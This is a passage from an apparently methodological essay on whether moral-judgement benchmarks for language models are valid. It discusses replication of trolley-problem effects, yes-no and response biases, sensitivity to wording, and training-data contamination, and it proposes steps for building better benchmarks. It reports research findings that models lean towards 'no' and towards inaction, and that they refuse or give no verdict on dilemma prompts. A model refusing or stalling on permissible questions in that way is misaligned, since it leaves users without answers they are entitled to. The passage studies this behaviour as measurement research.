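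Random combination doesn't solve everything, because one factor may change the effect of another. Christensen and colleagues asked 43 Spanish students whether they would carry out the act in each dilemma, on a scale from 1 (no) to 7 (yes). These are the averages for two of the factors:

| Who benefits | Harm is a means | Harm is a side effect | Effect of using harm as a means |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person acting, as well as others | 4.60 | 4.42 | +0.18 |
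| Only others | 3.87 | 4.68 | −0.81 |

With equal numbers of each kind of story, the average effect of using harm as a means is about −0.31. If 82% of the stories also saved the person acting, the average effect would be zero. The students would be just as opposed to using strangers as a means, but a model that matched their judgments perfectly would show no average effect of the distinction.

The +0.18 is weak evidence because it would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The whole pattern may also come from a few dilemmas, since the 46 dilemmas are spread over 16 combinations of factors, with only about three in each. The analysis also treated the students as a sample but not the dilemmas.

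Political science offers firmer evidence that the mix of cases can change a conclusion. *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, by de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai, reanalysed an experiment in which Americans chose between imaginary candidates with random characteristics. The candidate's sex had almost no average effect in races for Congress (−0.09 percentage points). But when the researchers weighted the candidates to resemble real members of Congress, Republican women were at a disadvantage and Democratic women had an advantage.

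The Moral Machine's nine human preferences are averages of the same kind. They describe how people respond to a computer-generated mix of imaginary crashes, so a builder who wants to know how people would respond to realistic crashes needs a different mix. Takemoto's comparison of models with people is still fair as long as both judge the same mix.

### Scoring an effect that isn't real

In the third illustration, a benchmark takes five human effects from published studies and gives a model one point for each effect it shows in the published direction. Four of the effects are real, but the fifth was a chance result, and people have no tendency either way.

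A model exactly like people will earn the four points for the real effects, assuming there are enough stories to measure them well. It has no tendency on the fifth factor, so its measured effect will fall slightly to one side or the other by chance and match the published direction half the time:

expected score = 4 + 0.5 = 4.5

Half a point can decide a ranking. Two models that are both exactly like people will get different scores half the time. A third model that shares the four real effects and has a genuine bias in the direction of the fluke will always score 5, even though it is less like people than the other two.

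A worse model can win more clearly if two of the five effects are flukes. A perfectly human-like model then scores 3, 4 or 5, with chances of 25%, 50% and 25%. A model that has both spurious biases but gets one of the three real effects wrong always scores 4, so it beats the human-like model 25% of the time.

MoCa probably has no such problem with most of its factors. All four factors that Christensen and colleagues varied in their experiment moved students' answers in the direction MoCa predicts. Personal force lowered average willingness to act from 4.72 to 4.07, and using harm as a means lowered it from 4.55 to 4.24. Students were more willing to act when the victim would have died anyway (4.63 against 4.15) and, by a small and barely significant margin, when the act would also save themselves (4.51 against 4.28). Since MoCa seems to contain the same dilemmas, these results are good evidence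 about its stories but weaker evidence about others. The remaining factor, the target of the act, has only about ten stories.

### Collecting new human answers

The strongest defence of these benchmarks is that they don't depend on any theory or earlier result. A builder can take any set of stories, ask people what they think, and compare a model's answers with theirs. Even if every experiment in moral psychology failed to replicate, the share of people who said yes to a given story would stay the same. The method is also cheap. Nie and colleagues paid about $2,500 for 25 answers to each of 206 stories, including those about causation.

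This defence holds for scores based on majority answers, except for sampling noise in the labels. It also helps a lot with effects, because a builder who measures an effect in people on the benchmark's own stories will often notice that a published effect is missing and can drop it. That removes most of the problem in the third illustration. When people and models judge the same stories, an unusual story also affects both.

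Old findings influenced which stories are in the benchmark, and collecting new answers does not undo that. Nie and colleagues chose some of their causation stories in pairs because the original papers had found a significant difference between the two versions. Luck probably exaggerated some of those differences, and new answers will correct their size. But the set will still contain too many stories in which the factor matters, so the average effect will be larger than it is for stories in general. They avoided this kind of selection for the moral stories by transcribing everything in each paper, but the benchmark is still limited to the kinds of case that interested the original psychologists. Lin gives a test made up only of trolley problems as an example of one that covers too little of morality.

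The names of the factors also come from old research, and new answers can't show that a name is right. For example, the study in 45 countries tested Greene's definition of personal force, which is based on muscular force. Christensen and colleagues rejected that definition as an attempt to preserve the original interpretation of his results. They call a dilemma personal if the agent has to carry out the harm, with or without an instrument, and not just set off a process that causes it. MoCa defines personal force in almost the same words, so shooting someone might count as personal force for MoCa, though it doesn't for Greene. The replication is therefore strong evidence for Greene's factor and somewhat weaker evidence for the closely related one that MoCa scores.

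A benchmark builder must also decide whose answers to collect. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) asks of ETHICS, "moral according to whom?", and doubts that the benchmark's few annotators could reveal a general moral faculty. Collecting more answers does not necessarily help. Delphi, a system trained to predict moral judgements, drew on 1.75 million of them, but *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that most came from educated crowdworkers in the United States.

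Finally, a match on these stories may not predict a match on others. According to *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), researchers can extend such a result only if they know something about how the stories were chosen and if the stories were not in the model's training data. A model whose training data included the footbridge case thousands of times may agree with people about it more closely than about a new dilemma of the same kind, even if researchers collect new human answers to it.

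The defence therefore supports a claim such as "this model gives the same answer as the majority of 100 British and American adults on 80% of these stories". The broader claim that "this model has human-like moral judgement" would also require evidence about other stories, other people and how the answers come about.

### Whether a model should copy people

Even if an effect is large, replicates everywhere and is correctly labelled, rewarding a model for copying it may be a bad idea. Nie and colleagues raise this objection themselves, noting that people's moral intuitions have well-documented biases that nobody would want in a model. Their documentation also says that MoCa is "not a certification task" and that a high score does not show that a model is aligned with people in general.

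For example, the Spanish students were more willing to kill when they would be among those saved. This human tendency is understandable and may well be real, but a benchmark that rewards a model for sharing it is rewarding the model for approving of a killing more readily when the killer benefits.

It is not even clear which human tendency the model should share. Nie and colleagues cite research on self-driving cars in which people often favoured themselves in their own choices but wanted others to be altruistic. A model that imitates how people would act will differ from one that acts as people would like it to, and developers could claim that either one matches human data.

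Personal force is a harder case. If a man dies either way, it is difficult to see why it should matter whether a pole or a trapdoor sent him onto the track. But a strong reluctance to use violence directly probably prevents much harm in ordinary life, where pushing someone rarely saves five others. A designer might want that reluctance in a household robot but not in an adviser on hospital policy.

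One way to test whether people would defend an effect is to show them both versions of a story. In Feltz and May's meta-analysis, the difference between harm as a means and harm as a side effect, in cases without personal contact, was only a little over half as large when the same people judged both cases as when different people judged each. People who see both may decide that the difference matters less than their first reaction suggested, or they may just want to look consistent. Part of the effect remains, so people would not disown all of it on noticing it.

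Much of this depends on what the benchmark is for. A model meant to predict how the public will react to a policy should reproduce the public's biases. For a model meant to give advice, human answers are only evidence about what good advice would be, and they are better evidence on some questions than on others. Most people's view that one should not kill an unpleasant boss deserves far more weight than a 55% majority on a trolley case.

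Human answers also become a worse target as models improve. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* found that models matched or exceeded human experts at identifying morally relevant facts and weighing moral considerations. Suppose crowdworkers answer 10 of 100 stories wrongly because they overlook an important fact. A model that answers every story correctly will score 90%, while a model that repeats the crowdworkers' mistakes will score 100%. A model that repeats those mistakes and makes ten more on other stories will also score 90%, so the score alone cannot distinguish it from the model that made none.

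An alternative is to assess a model's reasoning against written criteria. *MoReBench* (2025) uses another model as the judge and compares its judgments with those of human experts who checked responses against each criterion. The experts agreed with one another well (a kappa of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). A trolley experiment that fails to replicate cannot affect a score like this. But someone still has to write the criteria, so the builder must choose whose standards to apply instead of whose answers to copy.

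Some critics go further and object to any fixed answer. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) summarises their argument that sorting moral cases into right and wrong is a category error, because it reduces a variety of reasonable values to one answer and leaves out deliberation. This argument is persuasive for cases that divide people. Reporting the whole distribution of answers would preserve more of that variety than a majority label does, though it would still leave out the reasons. The argument is much less persuasive for a case like the boss, where a model that approves of the killing is not just expressing a different reasonable value.

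A benchmark builder who still wants to score effects should decide beforehand which ones a good model ought to share. The builder can report the others as descriptions of the model, without scoring them. This distinction matters more because a model may exaggerate the biases it shares with people. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* cites Cheung and colleagues (2025), who found amplified cognitive biases in models' moral decisions.

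## Checking that a model's answers can be compared with people's

Even when a human effect is reliable and worth copying, a model can match it for the wrong reason. Suppose people refuse to push the stranger because he would die, while a model refuses because it tends to answer "no" to questions of any kind. Lin argues that a model's responses can be called human-like only if they still match people's when the prompt and the task change but the moral content stays the same. A model's answer should also change when the moral content does.

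### Small changes of wording

In 2023, Dillion and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, tested how well this match holds when the scenarios are reworded. They took 30 of the scenarios and changed a few words in each, sometimes a single letter, so that it looked almost the same but meant something quite different. They then asked 374 Americans to rate either the original or reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical).

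Four models rated both sets: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur, a version of Llama trained further on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments. The table gives some average ratings.

| Original act and reworded act | People | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him; to shave him | −2.94; +0.48 | −3.90; −3.82 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners; rightfully convicted ones | +2.60; −1.35 | +3.86; +3.81 |
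| Taking a shortcut in a marathon to win; running on the course to win | −2.51; +1.22 | −3.80; −3.90 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats; to kill rats | −2.78; +1.24 | −3.96; −1.59 |

Rewording the acts changed people's ratings by 2.20 points on average. It changed GPT-4o mini's by 0.42, GPT-3.5's by 0.75, Llama's by 1.18 and Centaur's by 1.25. The correlations between the models' ratings and people's were 0.97 to 0.99 for the original acts, but only 0.46 to 0.64 for the reworded ones.

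Part of this fall comes from the choice of rewordings. Some are absurd, such as closing the elevator door on "an elderly mosquito". People's ratings of the new acts were also more varied and closer to the middle of the scale, which by itself lowers a correlation. But running a marathon on the course is not absurd, and GPT-4o mini still rated it as harshly as cheating.

All four models are old, and Llama and Centaur responded to the new meanings more than the two GPT models did, so current models may not fail as badly. A builder can cheaply rerun the test on whichever model they are scoring.

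### How a high correlation can hide poor agreement

The near-perfect correlations on the original 30 acts are also less impressive than they look. People's average rating was −1.96 or lower for 14 of the acts and +2.40 or higher for the other 16, with nothing in between. A program that gave every good act +4 and every bad act −4 would therefore correlate with people at 0.99, the same figure as GPT-4o mini. The model behaved rather like that program. Its ratings were more extreme than people's for 29 of the 30 acts, and differed from them by about 0.9 points on average. (The full set of 464 includes milder acts, such as yelling at a server, so this calculation applies only to the 30.)

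A correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together. It ignores their level and their spread, as these invented figures show:

| Story | People who approve | Model's chance of approving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 10% |
| 2 | 60% | 20% |
| 3 | 65% | 30% |
| 4 | 70% | 40% |

The correlation is 1, yet most people approve of all four acts and the model usually rejects all four. Benchmark results that include a correlation should also include the average difference between the two columns and how often the majority answers match.

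Rankings of models can be more dependable than their scores. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on scenarios about cultural values, varying the topic and the role the model had to play. For 11 of the models, they also varied the language and the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are. The ranking stayed stable even when scores moved by more than 20% of the scale. If moral benchmarks behave similarly, "model A agrees with people more than model B" may be a safer claim than "model A agrees with people 72% of the time".

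### Labels, questions and refusals

Some changes to a prompt's wording should not affect a model's answer. In *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, Takemoto (2024) gave Moral Machine scenarios to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, and found that they broadly shared people's preferences for saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) repeated the experiment with the smallest Llama 2 chat model and got virtually identical results. They then replaced the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)", which often reversed the model's decisions. Swapping the labels between the two scenarios also made a notable difference. Small changes to the prompt easily disturbed the preferences of every model they tested.

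Oh and Demberg also found that Takemoto's program had not spread the features evenly over the two labels, which can make a preference for a label look like a moral preference. Suppose Case 1 spares the younger group in 60% of the scenarios. A model that always picks Case 1 will spare the young 60% of the time and the old 40%, so its average marginal component effect for age will be 0.20 even though age did not influence its choices. When they generated a balanced set, they found that some models were choosing at random on several features. Anyone who reuses Moral Machine scenarios for a benchmark should therefore check that the features are balanced across the labels as well as randomly combined.

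The same models answered accurately with every prompt when the scenario involved no conflict of values. The labels evidently mattered most where the model had no firm answer, and dilemma benchmarks collect such cases.

Oh and Demberg's models are also old. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* tested somewhat newer ones in March 2026, including the reasoning models o3 and o3-mini. The original prompt named the footbridge case without describing it and asked "Should I push?" or something similar. One variant described the case in full, and another asked whether pushing was morally permissible. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers.

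| Model | Named, "Should I…?" | Described, "Should I…?" | Named, "Is it morally permissible…?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 7 | 0 | 92 |
| o3-mini | 2 | 71 | 53 |
| o3 | 5 | 43 | 9 |

Depending on the prompt, o3-mini looks either less willing to push than almost any human sample or more willing than most. Only GPT-4o's answers about pushing were stable across prompts. On the switch case, the reasoning models were stable, with between 86% and 100% "yes" on every prompt, while GPT-4o went from 14% when the prompt only named the case to 100% when the prompt described it.

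On the original switch prompt, GPT-4o refused to answer or gave no clear verdict 69% of the time, probably because "Should I…?" sounds like a request for advice about a real killing. A scoring rule that treats everything except "yes" as "no" would count these answers as rejections and record an 86% majority against hitting the switch, so results should report refusals separately.

A model's answers can also depend on the date they are collected. The same version of GPT-4o, given the same prompt, answered yes to the switch dilemma 30% of the time on March 5 and 14% on March 14. The paper suggests that OpenAI may have changed a safety filter that runs outside the model. Against a fixed human baseline, the model's apparent agreement with people would have changed in nine days without any change to the model itself.

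### Leaning towards "no"

Refusing to push the stranger means doing nothing, and usually means answering "no", so a model biased towards inaction or towards the word "no" can appear to object to the killing.

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, and nine set a person's own interest against the good of a group (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). In the moral dilemmas, the models showed a stronger omission bias than people, meaning that they more often endorsed doing nothing, whether or not acting would break a moral rule.

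A second study, with 474 people, used logically equivalent questions in different forms. Most of the models leaned towards "no", so their advice flipped with the wording. A third study, with 491 people, found the same biases in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that the gap between the two forms of question in these dilemmas was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 for the models.

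This bias can imitate a moral effect. Imagine a model that has no moral views and answers "yes" to 30% of all questions. A benchmark takes its stories from several papers, and the papers happen to phrase their questions differently:

| Stories | Question | "Yes" answers | Sacrifices the model seems to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| With personal force | Do you approve of pushing him? | 30% | 30% |
| Without personal force | Do you object to hitting the switch? | 30% | 70% |

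The model appears to accept 40 percentage points fewer sacrifices when they require personal force. It would pass a test for the human aversion to pushing, even though the pushing had no effect on its answers.

Asking the same question after every story removes this artifact, but a bias towards "no" can still exaggerate a real effect, because it moves an undecided answer further than a firm one. Suppose that without the bias, a model would approve of the switch 95% of the time and of the push 50% of the time. On a standard logistic curve, a bias strong enough to cut approval of the push to 18% would cut approval of the switch only to 81%. The difference between the two cases would grow from 45 points to 63. This could explain some of the exaggerated human effects that researchers have found in models.

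Cheung and colleagues also looked for the source of the biases by comparing versions of Llama 3.1. According to Dolan, the version trained as a chatbot had both biases, while the version without that training had neither. Centaur also had neither, but it did badly on Schröder's reworded scenarios, so a model can pass one of these checks and fail another.

### The parts of the yes-no bias

A builder can measure the bias by asking about each story twice, once so that "yes" accepts the sacrifice and once so that "no" does. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of answers that accept the sacrifice under the two questions, then:

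stance = p₁ + p₂ − 1

bias = p₁ − p₂

Stance and bias both run from −1 to 1. The model with no views has p₁ = 0.30 and p₂ = 0.70 for every story, so its stance is 0, as it should be, and its bias is −0.40.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) found that this simple check is not enough. Huang gave 20 established moral dilemmas to ten much newer models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, at various levels of reasoning, and collected 1.35 million answers. A model might favor "yes" because of the word itself, its position among the options, or a tendency to affirm what the question proposes. Huang varied the order of the options to separate the effect of the word from that of its position. To isolate the tendency to affirm, Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and varied which label stood for which answer.

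Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched off had the largest ordinary yes-no bias, at −0.91, so the usual check would have failed it. But a pull towards the word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this bias and a pull towards the option printed last for the other −0.21, and the model had no clear tendency to affirm or deny. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning would have passed the usual check, because its ordinary bias was only −0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero. With neutral labels, however, it leaned towards affirming by 0.42, whether the question was about approving or opposing.

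In every setting, each model had at least one component that differed significantly from zero. Many components were tested without correction for multiple comparisons, so chance could explain some of these results, but it is very unlikely to explain a pull of 0.70 or 0.42. Newer models weren't consistently better. Claude Opus 5 had only small biases at maximum reasoning, but several with reasoning off.

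Reasoning helped unevenly. It reduced Sonnet 4.5's ordinary bias by 0.70. As Luna's reasoning effort rose, its pull towards affirming fell from 0.42 to 0.22, but its ordinary bias stayed at about −0.08, so the simple check of ordinary bias would not have detected the improvement. A "low" reasoning setting may provide no reasoning at all. Claude Sonnet 5 produced no reasoning text on 99% of calls at that setting. A benchmark should therefore record how much reasoning the model did.

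Huang's best remedy was to stop offering options and let the models state their decisions in their own words. Two other models then classified each decision. Both classifiers found a clear decision in 97.5% of 23,035 responses, and they never disagreed about which side a decision favoured. The results also agreed well with the same models' numerical ratings of the two courses of action (a median correlation of 0.87). A builder can therefore find out what a model's answer is before comparing it with anyone's. Huang did not set out to compare the models with people, so the results don't show that the models judge as people do.

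### Questionnaires written for people

Questionnaires have a similar problem, because a model may lean towards one end of the scale. Good personality questionnaires include reverse-keyed items to guard against this. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is a forward-keyed item and "I keep my cool" is a reverse-keyed one. An anxious person should agree with the first and disagree with the second, while somebody who agrees with everything will agree with both.

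Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, used this to separate traits from response bias in 56 models. On a five-point scale with a midpoint of 3, their model of an average answer is:

forward-keyed items: trait + bias

reverse-keyed items: (6 − trait) + bias

A model with a trait level of 3, the midpoint, and a bias of +1 averages 4 on both kinds of item. It looks fairly neurotic if only the forward items are scored, at 4, but calm if only the reverse items are, at 6 − 4 = 2. A researcher could produce either profile by choosing the items.

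Meyer and colleagues compared the models with 20,993 people on a 300-item personality inventory. People who scored higher on the forward items for neuroticism tended to score lower on the reverse ones (a correlation of −0.82). Among models, the correlation was +0.68. If traits and biases are independent, the share of the variation due to bias is (1 + correlation) ÷ 2, which gives 9% for people and 84% for models. Across all five traits, the share ranged from 9% to 16% for people and from 81% to 90% for models. Five of the models answered every item with the same number.

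The bias was smaller in more capable models. On a slightly different set of scales, it averaged 0.48 for models with downloadable weights and 0.23 for ten proprietary ones, compared with 0.09 for the average person. The profiles of Claude Opus and GPT-5.4 still changed substantially with the choice of items.

These scales measure personality and attitudes to risk, so the percentages may not hold for morality. But the problem also applies to the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which MoralBench uses, because its standard scoring averages the items for each concern without reversing any. A model that tends to pick high numbers will seem to hold every concern strongly, from fairness to purity. Differences between its scores are safer to interpret than the scores themselves, because subtracting one score from another removes a constant bias.

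Reverse-keyed items add a risk of clerical error. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) corrects an earlier audit in which the human answers to 13 such items had already been reversed but the models' answers had not. This error roughly doubled the apparent gap between models and people on those items.

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, tested the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and scales for sexism and racism on 17 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Rephrasing the items changed most models' answers no more than it changed 150 people's. Reversing the order of the answer options, which should not matter, changed many more answers. In the worst case, Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism scale.

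They also tested whether the scores predict the advice models give. The models advised on realistic dilemmas, such as whether to stand up to an authority figure, and GPT-4o rated how far the advice supported each moral concern. For all three questionnaires, the correlations between scores and advice were weakly positive at best, and some were negative. A model's questionnaire score for respecting authority is therefore a poor guide to whether it will tell a user to obey the boss. This fits the earlier finding that the questionnaire accounted for little of how GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 judged particular acts.

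Questionnaire items written for people probably don't fully explain why models' descriptions of themselves fail to match their behavior. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested models with 300 items about things that models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. The answers were highly consistent, but when 151 people rated samples of the models' responses, their ratings had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the models' self-descriptions. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as slightly more guarded. The traits tested were not moral ones.

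Contreras's study also gives reason for caution about using AI judges to check a questionnaire, as Jung and colleagues did. On a trait resembling helpfulness, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with other models' ratings and at 0.18 with people's. With 25 models, that difference is only just statistically significant.

### Dilemmas in the training data

Many people in the 45-country study already knew the trolley problem, but a language model has probably read all the standard cases and decades of argument about them. Lin lists the model's exposure as a threat to validity.

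The models have clearly learned the cases. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, one prompt named the trolley problem without describing it, and 100% of the answers from GPT-4o mini and o3-mini were to pull the lever. The details must have come from training. This is evidence that the models learned the case, but not that they memorised a verdict. A stricter test would give a model the first half of a published story and check whether it can reproduce the rest word for word, though even that would only show that the model had stored the text.

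Reproducing a published result on published scenarios can't settle whether a model's answers can be compared with people's. *A moral Turing test* (2026) reports that two versions of GPT-3.5 reproduced the difference between people's responses to personal and impersonal dilemmas, using scenarios from Greene and his colleagues. Those scenarios had been in print for years, so the models might have been sensitive to that difference or might have learned what people say about these particular cases.

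Schröder's results suggest recall, since the models often gave a changed sentence the rating that suited the familiar one. But models that had never seen the sentences could also make this error by missing details of the wording. Jung's results suggest that the models were not relying on recall, since most answered rephrased questionnaire items consistently, and the items were new, so the models could not have memorised them. But a paraphrase keeps the original meaning, and a model could have learned the usual response to an idea without storing the sentence.

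To separate recall from judgement, a builder needs versions for which they predict different answers:

| Version of the switch case | If the model recalls the usual answer | If it judges the case by the lives at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: five people on the main track, one on the side track | Divert | Divert |
| Nearly the same words, but ten people on the side track | Divert | Do not divert |
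| A new story with no trolley, in which diverting a danger kills one and saves five | No clear prediction | Divert |

Most tests use the first row, which can't distinguish the two. The second identifies a model that responds to the familiar words, and the third shows whether its judgement extends beyond them. People should answer all three versions too, because a new story may be less clear than the original, and that alone could lower a model's agreement.

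These tests become less useful over time. Newer models may have been trained on the papers that describe them, including the altered trolley cases those papers print, so a case that showed an older model was relying on recall may no longer detect recall in a newer one. A builder who wants to keep using the test has to keep writing new cases.

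## Gathering stronger evidence that a moral benchmark is valid

Altered cases, reversed questions and free-text answers can rule out several ways for a model to match people by accident, but they don't establish what a genuine match means. A builder who wants a score to count as evidence about moral judgement must also collect positive evidence, and must collect more of it to support a larger claim.

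### Moral performance and moral competence

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) distinguishes moral performance, which is giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. Users mostly need competence, since a model that responds to the right considerations should also do well on cases nobody has tested.

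Existing tests mostly measure performance. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 evaluations of language models' moral abilities. All but one scored verdicts, and 52 compared the model's judgements with a reference answer. Only 28 checked consistency, and 10 checked whether a verdict was at least reasonable.

The main obstacle to testing moral competence is that a model may reproduce what people have written about similar cases without weighing any moral considerations. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem. Their example is a sperm donation that superficially resembles incest. If a model condemns it for reasons that apply to typical incest but not to this case, the model has probably responded to the resemblance.

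Context makes testing even harder. Joshua May, who co-wrote the paper, gave UAB Reporter (2026) the example of lying to one's spouse, which is usually wrong but usually fine when planning a surprise party. Whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. A competent model has to distinguish details that matter morally from those that don't. Norms also vary between cultures, so a single answer key can't work for a model with users all over the world.

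Haas and colleagues recommend both adversarial and confirmatory tests. An adversarial test uses new cases in which imitation should lead to the wrong answer. A confirmatory test looks for signs of competence, such as an answer that changes when a relevant fact changes. A benchmark builder needs both, because passing an adversarial test rules out only the kind of imitation the test was designed to catch, and a model may pass a confirmatory test by imitation if the cases are familiar.

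Some definitions of competence require motivation, responsibility and concern for others. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that current language models are not competent by such definitions. No set of stories could test for concern, so a benchmark builder should use the weaker definition and say so.

### Step 1: State the claim

Before choosing any stories, the builder should write down the claim that a high score would support. The wording of that claim determines which later steps are necessary.

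| Claim | Steps needed |
|---|---|
| The model gives the majority's answer on 80% of these stories | 1, 3 and 5 |
| The model objects to personal force, as American adults do | 1 to 6 |
| A robot running the model will avoid violence | 1 to 7 |

The builder should also write down what result would make them withdraw the claim, because otherwise almost any result can look encouraging. For example, if a model exaggerates a human effect, readers may disagree about whether that is human-like or a failure. Bean and colleagues offer a checklist for defining the phenomenon, designing the task and metric, and interpreting the scores. It also works for auditing existing benchmarks.

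### Step 2: Choose effects that have replicated

The safest effects to score are those with a large preregistered replication, in which the researchers committed to an analysis before seeing the data. The effect of personal force qualifies, and so does its interaction with harm as a means, though only for Western participants. A builder should treat the effect of harm as a means without contact as exploratory until it appears in people's answers to the new stories. The scoring rule should exclude the effects of distraction and time pressure.

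A benchmark's builder must choose whether to score an effect's direction or its size. Direction is the safer default. The score should exclude any effect that a good model should not share.

### Step 3: Collect new human answers

When different people judge the two versions of a story, the number needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect is roughly:

people per group = 15.7 ÷ d²

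The 45-country study gives a realistic range of effect sizes for personal force. For d = 0.59, the speedboat estimate in the Eastern cluster, the formula gives about 46 people per group. For d = 0.29, the trolley estimate in the Western cluster, it gives about 190. Planning for the larger effect is risky, because a study with 46 people per group would detect an effect of 0.29 only about 28% of the time.

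Those numbers include only people who pass the attention checks. If a fifth of recruits fail, the builder needs to recruit about 240 people to keep 190.

Detecting an interaction takes more people, about 31.4 ÷ d² for each of the four stories, where d is now the size of the interaction in standard deviations. The Western interaction was about 0.56 for the trolley and 0.29 for the speedboat, so a study would need about 100 people per story for the trolley and 370 for the speedboat.

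A general claim needs a separate sample from each population it covers. With 190 people per version, testing three populations on a single pair of stories takes 1,140 people. Most benchmark builders will find it cheaper to limit the claim to one population. Haas and colleagues think the world may eventually need a joint effort to develop culturally specific tests, which suggests that one laboratory's baseline is far from representing humanity.

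The builder also has to decide whether each person judges one version or both. Asking for both gives more precise results but may shrink the effect. The builder should present the versions to the model in the same way.

### Step 4: Use many matched stories

More people can't make up for too few stories. Suppose approval varies between stories with a standard deviation of 0.25, and the builder compares one set of stories that involve force with an unrelated set that don't. To estimate the effect to within 0.05, the builder needs about 190 stories in each set:

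stories per set = 2 × (1.96 × 0.25 ÷ 0.05)² ≈ 190

(That this matches the number of people in the previous step is a coincidence.)

Few builders can write 380 good stories. Matching solves most of the problem, because two versions of one story share their setting, characters and stakes, and only the variation in the effect itself remains. Suppose the true effect varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the stories divide people about evenly. These combinations all estimate the average effect to within about 0.05:

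| People per version | Pairs of stories | Total answers |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 46 | 2,300 |
| 50 | 31 | 3,100 |
| 100 | 23 | 4,600 |

Using more stories and fewer people is cheaper if only the average matters. But 25 people are too few to label a single story reliably or to show which pairs produce the effect, so I would choose the last row. At the rate Nie and colleagues paid for MoCa, 4,600 answers would cost about $2,200.

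The analysis should treat both the people and the stories as samples, and the builder should publish the effect for each pair of stories. If leaving out one pair halves the average effect, the result depends heavily on that pair and is weak evidence about stories in general.

### Step 5: Cross the question formats

Models can give opposite answers to the same moral question depending on whether they choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words, according to a study that Haas and colleagues cite. Both versions of every story should therefore appear equally often in each format.

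A reasonable minimum is five question formats. Four are yes-or-no questions. "Yes" accepts the sacrifice in two of them and rejects it in the other two, with the options in each order once. The fifth format asks for a decision in free text. With 24 pairs of stories and 20 answers to each question, that makes 4,800 answers per model, and collecting them costs far less than recruiting people.

It is better to require the effect to have the same direction in all five formats, and to report the smallest effect along with the average, than to rely on the average alone. Averaging removes a bias that pushes equally in opposite directions, but it also hides cases where a model's effect appears in only one format. Some of the human participants should see the reversed question too, since people's answers also shift a little with wording.

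### Step 6: Add cases where the effect should vanish

A model might rate pushing as less acceptable because the word "push" appears mostly in stories about violence. The builder can test this by adding stories in which the agent uses the same muscular force on something that isn't a person. For example, someone could save five strangers' cars from a runaway truck by shoving a sixth car into its path or by releasing that car's brake remotely. If the model rates shoving the car as harshly as shoving a man, the harsh rating is not a response to the use of force against people.

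A control story needs room for the effect to appear. Nearly everyone would approve of pushing a sandbag to save five lives, so a model with a bias against the word "push" might still answer "yes" every time. In the car story, somebody loses a car and only cars are saved, so it should divide people more.

People also have to judge the control stories, because the prediction that the effect disappears in them could be wrong. Showing that an effect is negligible takes more data than detecting an effect. If the true effect is zero, a builder needs about 430 people per version, pooled over the control stories, to have an 80% chance of showing that the effect is smaller than 0.2 standard deviations in either direction.

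As another control, the builder can change details that shouldn't matter, such as the weekday, the town or the characters' names, and check that the model's answer stays the same. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) applies this idea to reasons by testing whether a model picks out the same moral features of a case after irrelevant changes. This avoids using another model to judge whether the features are correct, which would require a model that already has the ability being tested.

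### Step 7: Test whether scores predict conduct

Lazar argues in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (2026) that the ability to recognise and understand reasons can exist without the disposition to act on them, and vice versa. A benchmark made of stories tests at most the ability. To support a claim about behaviour, the builder needs tasks in which the model acts, such as controlling a simulated warehouse robot that can stop a runaway cart by shoving a bystander or by closing a gate.

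The outcome is uncertain enough to be worth testing. In Jung and colleagues' study, questionnaire scores did not predict the models' advice. Even in people, answers to hypothetical questions only modestly predicted decisions about real shocks.

A correlation between scores and conduct is not sufficient, because more capable models may do better at both. Kearns found that size predicts benchmark performance so strongly that attempts to extract separate abilities from many scores tend to recover little more than model size. The remedy is to calculate how much the moral score predicts once general capability is taken into account. If the score and the conduct each have the same correlation with capability, the formula is:

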